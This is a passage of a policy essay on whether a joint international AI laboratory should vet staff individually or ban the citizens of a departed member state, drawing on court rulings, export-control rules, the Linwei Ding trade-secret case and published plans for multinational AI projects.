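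In the International Court of Justice's *Application of the CERD* (2021), the judges distinguished "origin", a bond to a national or ethnic group that a person has at birth, from nationality, a legal status that states control and that can change during a lifetime. The convention also expressly excludes distinctions between citizens and non-citizens. The Court upheld the United Arab Emirates' objection to its jurisdiction by eleven votes to six.

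Qatar had warned that governments could then target an ethnic group and cite only citizenship as the official reason. The judges accepted that the convention covers measures with a racially discriminatory purpose or effect, so using citizenship as a pretext might still breach it. But they held that side effects on people born in Qatar, or on the relatives of Qataris, did not amount to racial discrimination.

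The ruling concerned one treaty and did not establish that the expulsions were lawful. The Court did not rely on case law under regional human rights treaties because those treaties protect people "without distinction of any kind" and so reach further than the convention. It also considered, but declined to follow, a stricter test used by the committee of experts that supervises the convention. The committee counts different treatment by citizenship as discrimination unless the treatment serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it.

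Elsewhere, a court would most likely ask whether the laboratory's ban is proportionate. Protecting a valuable model from theft is a legitimate aim. The judge would then ask whether excluding all forty citizens of the departed member helps to achieve it, whether a milder measure would work about as well, and whether the harm to the forty is disproportionate to the benefit. Bans are most vulnerable on the second question, because the employer has to explain why it could not vet people individually instead.

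The difference between citizenship and origin also affects how the laboratory words its rule. The racial discrimination convention probably would not apply if the host state refused permits to the departed member's citizens, but refusing everyone born there, including people who had since become citizens of another member, would classify people by origin. National courts do not always distinguish the two in the same way. One Dutch court found that stripping Dutch nationality from dual citizens convicted of terrorism was direct discrimination by ethnic origin. In a post published by the Asser Institute, a legal research centre in The Hague, Dresen objects that the court confused nationality with ethnicity.

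### Iranian students in the Netherlands

In December 2006 the UN Security Council called on states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals in subjects that could help Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. In response, the Dutch government in 2008 banned teaching such subjects to Iranians unless the education minister granted an exemption. It also closed certain sites to them, including the Borssele power station, the research reactors at Delft and Petten, and URENCO's plants. Because the site closures applied only to Iranians, they would not have stopped A. Q. Khan, who was Pakistani.

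Twente University went further for a time and barred all students from Iran, arguing that it could not keep them out of open lectures, according to DutchNews.nl's *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012).

A student, a doctoral candidate and a professor, all Dutch-Iranian nationals living in the Netherlands, challenged the ban and won in the district court in February 2010. The government appealed, and in July it rewrote the rule, explaining its reasons in the official gazette (Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2007* (2010)). It dropped the site ban as too remote from what the Security Council had asked for. The minister would now refuse an exemption only if the risk of knowledge reaching Iran's weapons programmes was unacceptably great, and anyone refused could object and then appeal. The government acknowledged that Iran would not obviously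 benefit from what a refugee with dual nationality had learned. In the government's view, the ban now covered only particular Iranians who posed a risk.

The government lost again in the appeal court in 2011. Those judgments protected only the people who had sued, so the government kept applying the rule to other Iranians while it took the case to the Supreme Court. It argued there that it had to carry out the Security Council's resolution, and that the resolution itself distinguished between Iranians and everyone else.

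The Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) rejected this on 14 December 2012. According to the court's summary, the judges asked how much freedom the resolution left the state, and whether the state had done everything it could to reconcile the resolution with its duty not to discriminate by nationality. They found that the resolution did not require a distinction by nationality. Other countries had carried it out without one, and the judges were unconvinced by the government's reasons why the Netherlands could not.

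The rule that failed in court already included an individual assessment, but only for Iranians. The UN loyalty boards had the same defect because they examined only Americans. The state could still refuse someone it had reason to distrust, and the judges did not hold that Iranian students were harmless.

Busstra (2014), in *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference*, criticised the Dutch Supreme Court for following two European courts too readily instead of working out for itself how UN obligations rank against fundamental rights. Busstra advised the Dutch foreign ministry, which had lost the case, but the objection is to the reasoning more than the result. If other courts follow the Dutch judges, a host state will not be able to defend a nationality rule just by pointing to a treaty or resolution that seems to require it.

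By May 2013 the ministry had received only 13 requests for an exemption, according to the minister's answer to members of parliament (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Jasper van Dijk (SP) en Van Meenen (D66)* (2013)). Four of the students turned out not to need one. Of the other nine, the minister exempted two and refused seven. The answer gives no reasons, so all seven may have been real risks, but an individual assessment that turns down most applicants is not much less restrictive than a ban. Nobody counted the students who applied to another country after reading the rule.

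The government then extended the requirement to every nationality, including the Dutch. At the same time, it cut the list of restricted subjects from nine broad fields, such as rocket fuels and vacuum technology, to six items at a single university in Delft (Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2012* (2013)). One of the six was a student rocket project. The government explained that only the most advanced knowledge needed protection, but this had been equally true in 2010. Officials probably defined the danger more carefully once Dutch students had to fill in the forms too. The founders of a joint laboratory could create the same pressure by applying any vetting rule to the staff of all members.

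The embargo lapsed under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and returned with UN sanctions in September 2025. The new Dutch rule (Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2012* (2026)) again requires people of all nationalities to get an exemption, but the list of covered fields has grown to 14, including advanced computer simulation and related computer science. The ministry checks whether applicants have a personal, academic or professional network in Iran. It asks them to cover the photograph on their passport copy because it recognises that the papers can reveal ethnicity. The test will still mostly affect people with Iranian families, whatever passport they hold. It applies only to newcomers, so it offers no model for dealing with people who already know the secrets.

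### American arms technology in foreign factories

American arms-export rules continue to apply to military technology after a foreign company lawfully receives it. For years, such a company could need separate permission to show American drawings to an employee with a second nationality. The law firm Akin Gump wrote in *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011) that this effectively forced companies to collect their workers' nationalities and countries of birth.

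Canadian human rights law forbids many such nationality restrictions. Workers at defence companies in Ontario and Quebec complained to provincial human rights commissions that employers had reassigned or rejected them because of their birthplace or second citizenship, and some of the companies settled. Employers there had trouble obeying both American and Canadian law.

The United States changed its rule on foreign companies' staff in August 2011. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) notes that most commenters on the proposal had complained of conflicts with foreign human rights laws and the burden of compliance. One commenter wanted to keep the test of nationality or birthplace and cited three engineers whom American prosecutors had recently pursued, Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. Officials replied that the rule would not have affected them because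 all three were naturalised American citizens, and added that all three would have failed the new test anyway. It is much harder to be sure of such a result when an employer has only a person's own answers to a questionnaire than after a criminal investigation has uncovered that person's contacts.

The current eCFR text, *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, covers international organisations as well as companies, so it could apply to a joint laboratory that received American military technology. It has two main routes for unclassified material. Employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland need no individual permission. An employer whose national law prevents it from using that exemption can instead rely on security clearances from the host government, or screen its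 staff and have them sign non-disclosure agreements.

The employer screens for "substantive contacts" with about two dozen restricted countries. Such contacts include regular travel, a home or a salary there, business relationships, continued allegiance, and recent or continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals. Nationality alone does not bar anyone. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, the law presumes a risk, and the employer needs the State Department's agreement to go ahead.

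Suppose the departed member joined that list. The engineer phones his mother, a national of that country, every week, so on a literal reading he has a continuing contact. The State Department wrote in 2011 that it did not intend to deny access over family ties that posed no risk of diversion, but that relatives in government would need closer scrutiny. A cautious employer might still follow the literal text and reassign him. Screening also costs money, and another law firm, Crowell, in *Export Controls*, described the required procedures and record-keeping as significant obligations for foreign companies.

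### NASA and Russian physicists in Europe

In September 2025 NASA confirmed that it had cut Chinese nationals off from its buildings, materials and networks. Bloomberg News had reported that the measure affected people with American visas who worked with the agency as contractors, students or university scientists, and that some found out when they could no longer log in. NASA's public statement cited the security of its work and mentioned no individual assessment. Congress had restricted NASA's cooperation with the Chinese state and Chinese-owned companies since 2011, but that restriction is closer to an affiliation rule, while the 2025 measure applied to Chinese citizens regardless of who employed them.

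Europe's position is less clear. In the same month, the European Commission updated the EU's list of dual-use items (goods and technology with both civilian and military uses), adding equipment for quantum computing and chip-making. The list does not tell employers to reject anyone for their nationality. Yet T-invariant's *The Passport Black Mark* blames the update for a wave of refusals of Russian scientists, and reports that the University of Bonn barred 65 Russian master's students from one track of study. It argues that institutions exclude all Russians because that is simpler than working out which ones are safe.

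The article's main example is Nikita Asmedianov, an experimental physicist who fled Russia in September 2022 and began a doctorate in Israel. A French fusion start-up offered him a job, but France refused him a visa on the ground that he was a danger to its people. The consul said he had been given no explanation to pass on. The company withdrew its offer and dismissed its Russian staff, including a man who had worked there for several months. Asmedianov appealed to a court in Nantes and began preparing for job interviews in China.

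This is one man's account, and it does not show that his citizenship was the reason. He had spent six years at a Russian state institute, and his software models explosions. T-invariant acknowledges that such research has military uses, but says he never took part in military projects. Either the institute or the software might have worried a security officer even if the physicist had been French. Without reasons, neither he nor anyone else can tell whether France assessed him individually or considered only his citizenship, and other Russian physicists will probably assume it considered only his citizenship.

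### Weighing a ban against individual assessment

A nationality ban is faster than individual assessment. The Pentagon removed about sixty Turks in less than eight weeks, while a serious check of sixty engineers could take many months, during which some of them might copy files. But a laboratory can act just as quickly without dismissing anybody by suspending the departed member's citizens from its most sensitive systems on the day of the break and restoring access as each check finishes. The suspension might never be lifted, however. The United Nations barred Yakimetz from its building until his contract ran out, so the laboratory would need to set a deadline and pay people while they waited.

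A ban also treats everyone in the group alike. Its advantage over a bad assessment is that nobody has to judge which Russians are good ones, a task that invites prejudice and favours people with influential friends. But a ban doesn't apply to people outside the group who have similar ties. The engineer would lose his job, while a colleague from another member whose wife came from the same city and whose in-laws lived there would keep their job without being questioned.

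Individual assessment is weakest against coercion. An interviewer can find debts and past employers, but an honest man may not know that the police will later put pressure on his family. A nationality ban removes him before they do. The counterargument is that citizenship is a poor guide to who can be coerced. The State Department agreed in 2011 that people who had given up a former nationality needed no screening for it, but their relatives may still be at risk in that country. If one person could steal the laboratory's best model alone, managers could reasonably keep anyone with close family under the departed member's control out of that post. This would also be a general rule, but it would match the danger more closely than a nationality ban and would cover colleagues of other nationalities who have in-laws there.

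The main argument for individual assessment is its accuracy, which depends on the quality of the check. With the error rates assumed earlier, checking the sixty removed about three harmless people, compared with 59 under a ban, but missed half of those who would leak. A laboratory that cannot get records from the departed member may do worse. The fairness argument also has limits, because strangers question a person about family and money, and sometimes use evidence that the person cannot see.

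Employers also expect individual assessment to help them recruit, since good engineers will avoid a laboratory that might dismiss them over a dispute between governments. Assessment helps only if applicants can see that it is real. A refusal without reasons, like the one Asmedianov received, will deter them about as much as a ban would.

None of these rulings concerned a secret worth billions. The Dutch judges ruled on university teaching, and the American screening rule excludes classified material. Courts would probably give a laboratory more leeway to protect its best model, but it would still have to show why individual checks would not be enough.

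### What a workable assessment would involve

The laboratory should start from a list of sensitive posts, as the Council of Europe did. Everyone in those posts would go through the same procedure, whatever their nationality. If a member state left, anyone with ties to it would go through the procedure again. This would avoid the defect in the Dutch rule and catch people whom a passport check would miss.

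*Implementation Considerations* (2011), the American government's guidance for employers on substantive contacts, is a usable starting point for the content. It recommends looking at a person's record of trustworthiness at work along with their ties abroad, and asking what each contact consists of, since contact alone need not disqualify anyone. Its sample questionnaire has 17 questions, on matters such as travel, foreign homes, payments from abroad, military or intelligence service, and relatives who work for a government. One question is whether the employee has ever passed on controlled data without permission. Someone who has done so is unlikely to admit it, but a lie on the form may give the employer grounds for dismissal later.

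The questionnaire asks about relatives who work for a foreign government but not about relatives whom a government could threaten, so the engineer could answer every question truthfully without mentioning his mother. The guidance is also too broad about former jobs, because it would generally disqualify anyone who had ever worked for the government of a restricted country. In a joint laboratory, that could exclude many of the departed member's scientists because they worked at the public institutes that recommended them. Assessors should instead ask what the person did there, how long ago, and whom they still speak to.

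The American rule leaves the decision to the employer, and the Dutch rule leaves it to a minister. An employer may be tempted to keep a brilliant engineer with worrying contacts, and a minister answers to one country's voters. A panel drawn from several of the remaining member states, with a security officer and someone from outside the person's own department, would balance these pressures better. It should be able to restrict access as well as grant or refuse it. The Dutch dropped conditional exemptions in 2013 because they saw no need for them, but a student can choose another course more easily than an engineer can change careers. The laboratory should also publish how many people the panel refuses from each member state, since the Dutch figures came out only because two members of parliament asked for them.

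A person who loses access should receive written reasons and be able to appeal to people who took no part in the first decision. Secret evidence makes this difficult. The EU's Court of Justice faced this problem in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze because a UN committee had linked him to al-Qaeda. In a 2013 passage that Busstra quotes, the judges said they would annul the measure unless at least one of the committee's stated reasons was specific, supported by evidence and enough by itself to justify it.

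The laboratory could adopt the same minimum. If a member reports that the engineer met an intelligence officer, the panel could tell the engineer the month, the city and the official post the officer claimed to hold, without revealing who saw them. He might then show that he was renewing his passport at the consulate. Even if a security-cleared lawyer examines the rest of the file, the engineer would need to know the main allegation beforehand, because such lawyers usually cannot discuss the file with their client after reading it. The European Court of Human Rights recognised this problem in 2009 in a case about terrorism suspects in Britain. If the member will not release even that much, the panel could keep the engineer away from the most sensitive systems for a fixed period while it looks for its own evidence, but it should not dismiss him on an accusation he has never heard.

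## Staff security at AI companies and in plans for a joint AI project

Denying an engineer access to sensitive systems protects only the information stored in them. An AI laboratory's most valuable secrets include both files and what its researchers know.

### What an insider could take

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with all of them and enough computers can run the model. The files can be terabytes, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that someone with unrestricted access could copy them easily.

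Someone who stole a model's weights would get the product of a training run without paying for it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the most expensive run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, excluding salaries, but warned that such estimates are unreliable. Stolen weights also lose value quickly, because freely downloadable models catch up. According to the paper, these models were more than six months behind the best closed ones overall, and only about three months behind in some abilities. A rival who stole the best model would therefore gain a lead of months, unless the laboratory was much further ahead of its competitors than companies were in 2025.

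Code and design documents are smaller than weights, and more people need them for their daily work. A researcher can remember training methods, including which experiments failed, without copying anything. AI developers mostly keep their methods as trade secrets because patents would reveal them. Abecassis and colleagues think that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite having ample computers and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. If so, an experienced team may be worth more to a hostile state than the weights of last year's model.

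An insider can also do damage without stealing anything. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a plan for an American government project, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes letting any technical staff member halt a training run that looks dangerous. She acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power, and suggests requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour.

| What is at risk | How an insider takes or harms it | What cutting access achieves |
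|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copies very large files | Protects them, unless the person already has a copy |
| Code and design documents | Copies small files, takes notes or photographs | Protects later versions |
| Training methods | Remembers them | Stops the person learning more |
| Training runs | Halts or alters them | Prevents new sabotage, but not hidden changes made earlier |

Outsiders can learn a good deal without help from staff. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers so that it imitates the existing model. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with an OpenAI model, according to AI Frontiers. A laboratory that sold access to its models would still be exposed to distillation even if it dismissed every citizen of a departed member.

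### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft by an AI company's employee involved documents about computing infrastructure rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that three years later he began copying documents about the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models. By April 2023 he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

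During this period Ding was secretly discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government. That December, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google, he downloaded the documents to his own computer.

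A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors had argued that the documents let him "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. His lawyer replied that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)).

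On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria let the theft convictions stand, although he found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly 190,000 dollars in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts at 2,500 dollars and Business Today (2026) puts at 25,000.

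Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the United States imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus, and three of MiraclePlus's funds and partnerships. The law behind the sanctions applies to foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not a government was involved.

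The case shows how unstable statistics on spies can be. A researcher counting convictions in February 2026 would have recorded the man as an economic spy for China, but by September would have had to reclassify him as a thief who had wanted to start a company.

A ban on Chinese citizens would have kept Ding out of Google, but also every other Chinese engineer there. A rule against employees of Chinese institutions would have missed him when he was hired, though repeat checks look for ties like his later dealings with the start-up. Google cut his access when he resigned, eight months after he had finished uploading. An alarm on large transfers to personal accounts, which would have worked equally well on an American, might have caught him in 2022.

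Two other recent American cases come from neighbouring industries. According to the US Department of Justice, Chenguang Gong, a dual US-Chinese citizen, received 46 months in prison for taking more than 3,600 files from a Californian company, including files on sensors for detecting missile launches. An Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal chip designs and was sentenced to time served (The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*). Three cases can't show which nationalities steal most, but a company that watched only its Chinese citizens would have missed the Israeli, and might have missed Gong if it had recorded him only as an American.

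### What a company can do by itself

Some AI companies decide how strictly to guard a model by how dangerous it could be. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections as a precaution, because the company could no longer clearly rule out that the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons posed a serious risk. Under such a policy, the model's abilities determine when security is tightened, regardless of the staff's nationalities.

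Companies cannot search police or intelligence files as a government can. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. But a government that helps will probably want a say in whom the companies employ.

The United States already issues security clearances to staff at defence contractors, controls what foreign nationals there may see, and places its own officials in contractors' plants. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that a company open to investors from all over the world should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. He would let the host government insist on vetting the company's technical staff to prevent espionage. An AI company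 that accepted this would have the same difficulty as the United Nations had in 1953, because one government would be judging people on whom the whole project depended.

### Where leading researchers come from

A strict clearance system would probably exclude many of the best people. According to AI Frontiers, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China by some measures. The figure comes from the think tank MacroPolo and covers roughly the top fifth of researchers. It is some years old, and newer research groups may have changed the balance.

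MacroPolo counted people by where they took their first degree, which is a poor guide to citizenship. Its method counts someone who studied in Beijing and became Canadian as Chinese, and a Chinese citizen who went to college in Boston as American. A security office that excluded Chinese citizens would therefore lose a different group from the one in the figure, and probably a smaller one, since some of the graduates counted as Chinese must have changed nationality.

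Abecassis and colleagues got a very different result. In October 2025 they took the 100 most-cited researchers listed under "machine learning" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, and found that 87 came from or worked in a country other than the United States and China. This definition is broad enough to include an American in London, a Chinese professor in Singapore and a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California. Citations also build up over a career, so the list favours older researchers over the people now training the largest models.

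MacroPolo's figure suggests that an American project would lose a great deal by refusing people with Chinese backgrounds. The other figure suggests that a group of middle powers could find enough talent among people with ties to them, though a tie does not mean that someone would move. Neither figure measures what a joint laboratory would lose if one member left. To estimate that, the laboratory would need to count its own staff by citizenship and post, and assess how hard each person would be to replace.

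Vetting delays also make it harder to recruit talented staff. An American background check can take months or even years, and according to AI Frontiers, investigators probably could not complete one for many of the people a secret project would want. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told the magazine that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on protecting weights, thinks this objection exaggerates what security requires. RAND describes five levels of protection, and the highest should withstand the most capable state intelligence services. Even at that level, Nevo said, the strictest rules would cover only small groups, because most work in a laboratory does not require permission to read the full weights of the best model. If he is right, a laboratory could employ hundreds of people without full government clearance,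 as long as it kept them away from a few machines. This would do less to protect training methods, which those employees would need to know to do their jobs.

### The case for watching everyone

Even if a laboratory removed one country's citizens, an intelligence service that wanted its secrets would have plenty of other people to recruit. AI Frontiers describes services with more than a thousand staff, which could approach people at every level of a project while their hackers attacked its networks.

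The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted broader monitoring after Edward Snowden, a contractor with a security clearance, leaked its files in 2013. Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, said the agency had to accept that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". The NSA began to require two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data. It also monitored all staff for unusual behaviour and had independent auditors check for rule breaches.

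In some ways, these measures suit the danger from a departed member better than a passport check does, because nobody has to guess which government will turn hostile. A two-person rule would also help an engineer under pressure from his home country, because he could truthfully tell its police that he cannot copy the weights alone.

Monitoring detects unusual conduct, so it can miss a researcher who memorizes documents that his job requires him to read. According to AI Frontiers, staff at Los Alamos lived behind fences, and the FBI checked everyone on the wartime bomb project. Yet Klaus Fuchs was allowed to work there because Britain had vouched for him, and he passed on the design of the bomb. The security team can also abuse monitoring by searching the records of staff of one nationality more closely than the rest. The laboratory could reduce that risk by having auditors check whose records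 the team opened.

Staff also notice things that software misses. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying a procedure of the American nuclear regulator, in which three people outside an employee's chain of command review the employee's technical objection. The employee can stay anonymous by having someone else present the case, and can appeal. She proposes this for safety concerns, but a laboratory could use the same channel for suspicions about colleagues. Frits Veerman needed such a channel when he suspected A. Q. Khan. It would need a penalty for malicious reports, because staff might otherwise use it against colleagues from a country that was in the news.

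### What the plans provide for staff

Several groups have published plans for a joint AI project. The one closest to a treaty is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft text. The plan has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Its author calls it work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. Its gaps show which questions a negotiator would still have to settle.

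The draft has no clause on withdrawal, staff or vetting, but its rules on voting and contracts would still greatly affect the citizens of a member that left. The organisation would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, so most engineers would be company employees rather than international officials. They would not swear an oath of independence or have access to an administrative tribunal unless the contract provided for both. Their protection would come from the employment law of the country where they worked.

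The draft requires a two-thirds majority for a list of major decisions, such as when to release a model's weights. Staffing is not on the list, and everything else is decided by a simple majority. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could decide alone what happened to staff who were citizens of a departed member, unless the other members could argue that removing staff was a matter of enforcing the agreement, which is on the list.

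That member could also keep access to parts of the project itself, which would be a much larger danger than the knowledge of sixty foreign engineers. Forethought wants to divide the encrypted weights among the founding members, if this is technically feasible, so that unlocking them requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders. It also wants every founder's leaders to have access to switches that can shut down the data centres. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project. If one of the nine founders left, the remaining eight could still supply the six consents needed to unlock the weights. But a hostile government would still have access to the switches unless the treaty revoked it. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and some of it might be on the departed member's own soil, guarded and maintained by local people.

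Forethought suggests that other countries could press the United States to share control by threatening to ban their citizens from American AI projects. It also lists access to foreign talent among the reasons for the United States to join a shared project. A government that had used such a threat to get into the project could use it again when it left. It could easily enforce a ban on people who were on loan or paid by its universities. To enforce one on an engineer who lived abroad on a foreign salary, it would have to put pressure on him through his passport, property or family, as Turkey did with its officers at NATO.

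Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of middle powers without the United States or China. They want it to offer good salaries, large computers and an ethical purpose to "call home" leading researchers. They expect people to join "in the service of their homelands and of humanity". That appeal may well work, but it is in tension with the principle that international officials serve only the organisation. If a country left the partnership, researchers who had joined to serve it would have a reason to leave too, one that ordinary employees lack.

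Their plan does not cover vetting, clearances or a member's departure. It would let members contribute talent as well as money and computers, so some staff would probably be on loan. It also suggests that members regularly share research findings and agree on how to share industrial secrets they develop together. A member that left would therefore already have much of what its citizens knew. Removing those citizens from the project would protect later work, but limiting what the laboratory sent to each government would have protected more.

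The European plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), gives more attention to security. It proposes starting with EU members, their close neighbours and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Several tiers of membership would let the institution grow while protecting sensitive technology, and its own teams would do the work that needs close security. The plan favours setting up the institution as a joint undertaking under EU law. If the institution used the EU's staff rules, Canadians and Britons would need exceptions from the start, and those exceptions would be easy to withdraw if their governments fell out with the other members.

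Bostrom doubts that any version of a "CERN for AGI" could keep its secrets, because its staff would come from all over the world and some might have diplomatic protection. This is a serious objection to a laboratory open to nearly 200 countries, and he thinks secrecy would be daunting even among allies. But his own model does not avoid the problem, because the leading American companies also employ people from many countries, as the Ding case shows. His model involves one government instead of several, so decisions about staff are quicker and foreigners have less say in them.

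Bostrom's plan has no member states, so no state can leave it. A country that quarrelled with the United States would remain a shareholder, and Bostrom wants the US government to promise not to force foreign shareholders to sell. He proposes no such promise for foreign employees, so a hostile country's investment fund could be more secure in its shareholding than an engineer from that country would be in their job.

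Hastings-Woodhouse writes about a purely American project and so doesn't discuss other members' staff, but one of her suggestions would help a joint laboratory. She suggests putting the team that develops ways of verifying AI treaties outside the core project, with lighter clearances, because its work is less sensitive and benefits from foreign partners. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out a joint experiment on verifying nuclear tests in 1988, while they were still adversaries. A joint laboratory could offer such work to people who lose access to its models, many of whom would be well qualified for it.

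### An illustration: a nine-member laboratory loses a member

In this invented example, a laboratory has nine members, as in Forethought's draft, but it employs its own staff and has a tribunal. Its rules do not require staff to hold a member's nationality. One member government leaves overnight and calls the laboratory a threat. Ninety of the 900 people who work there are citizens of that country.

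The founders prepared for this by listing the sensitive posts and setting aside a reserve fund. The host state agreed to let staff stay and work for other employers for a year after their posts end. On the day a member leaves, the treaty also cancels its clearances, shutdown keys and power to object to staff.

Four of the ninety are in different positions. The official trains models and has three years left on his contract. The seconded engineer maintains the computers and is on loan from a state institute. The affiliated user tests models for dangerous abilities and is paid by a university in the departed member. The dual national is an official in the security team and also a citizen of the host state.

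| Person | When | Access | Pay | Residence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | First day | Loses weights and training code, keeps email and office | Full | Unchanged | Written reasons and a right to reply |
| Official | First month | Does verification work during the check | Full | Unchanged | Can ask a panel to end the suspension |
| Official | First year | Panel restores, limits or refuses access within six months | Full until the contract ends | Until a year after the contract ends | Tribunal |
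| Seconded engineer | First day | Loses all systems | Reserve fund pays if the institute stops | Permit stays valid | None against the end of the loan |
| Seconded engineer | First month | Explains her work to colleagues without logging in | Reserve fund, for up to three months | Permit stays valid | Can apply for a direct contract |
| Seconded engineer | First year | If hired, goes through the same check as the official | Laboratory salary if hired | A year from the end of the loan, longer if hired | Tribunal, if the laboratory refuses to consider her |
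| Affiliated user | First day | Loses unreleased models, keeps his own results | University, or reserve fund if it stops | Permit stays valid | Written reasons |
| Affiliated user | First month | No change while he looks for a new institute | As before, for up to three months | Permit stays valid | Review by the panel |
| Affiliated user | First year | Same check, if a remaining member's institute hires him | New institute | A year, longer with a new post | Review by the panel, but no tribunal |
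| Dual national | First day | Loses security systems, keeps email and office | Full | Permanent, as a citizen | Written reasons and a right to reply |
| Dual national | First month | Does other work during the check | Full | Permanent | Can ask a panel to end the suspension |
| Dual national | First year | Panel decides within six months | Full until the contract ends | Permanent | Tribunal |

The first-day suspension is hard on people who have done nothing wrong, and a court might find it unlawful if it depended only on citizenship. The laboratory should therefore also suspend anyone else in a sensitive post whose earlier vetting recorded close ties to the departed member. The security team should review the past year's downloads by all 900 people that same day. A review that started from the day of the break would miss anyone who, like Ding, had finished copying months earlier.

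The six-month limit is realistic only if the laboratory gives priority to people in sensitive posts. Suppose it has ten investigators and each needs three weeks per person. Checking all ninety people would take 27 weeks, just over the limit. If forty of them hold sensitive posts, checking those forty would take 12 weeks, leaving time for disputed cases and for colleagues with similar ties.

Full pay is affordable. If sixty of the ninety are officials who earn 150,000 dollars a year, six months of their salaries comes to 4.5 million dollars, about 0.4 per cent of what Abecassis and colleagues expected the largest training run of 2026 to cost. The laboratory would also still get useful work from them.

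Whether the official gets his access back depends mostly on how much the panel can learn about him without his government's records. If the panel can't clear him, he might leave with what he remembers. But the weights he once worked on would be well out of date after a year, so the delay gives some protection even if he never regains access.

The seconded engineer has the hardest choice. If she goes home, she keeps her career but comes under the authority of a government that will want to know how the computers work. If she resigns from the institute to stay, her family may suffer for it. The laboratory has reason to make her an offer quickly, because she is less dangerous on its premises than back in her old ministry. It should not promise her access in return for breaking with her government, since an intelligence service could easily tell an agent to accept such a deal.

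The affiliated user has a year to find a new employer, while physicists in his position at CERN had more than two. Unless the remaining members' institutes have agreed to take over such contracts, the laboratory may lose the person who knows most about how its models could go wrong.

The dual national can't lose her right to live in the country, and the host state has years of records on her, so her check should finish first. Under a strict nationality rule she would be dismissed along with the official, while under the Council of Europe's rule her second passport would make her eligible to stay. Neither result depends on whether her brother still lives in the departed member's capital. The panel should ask about him, as it would about any colleague's family there.
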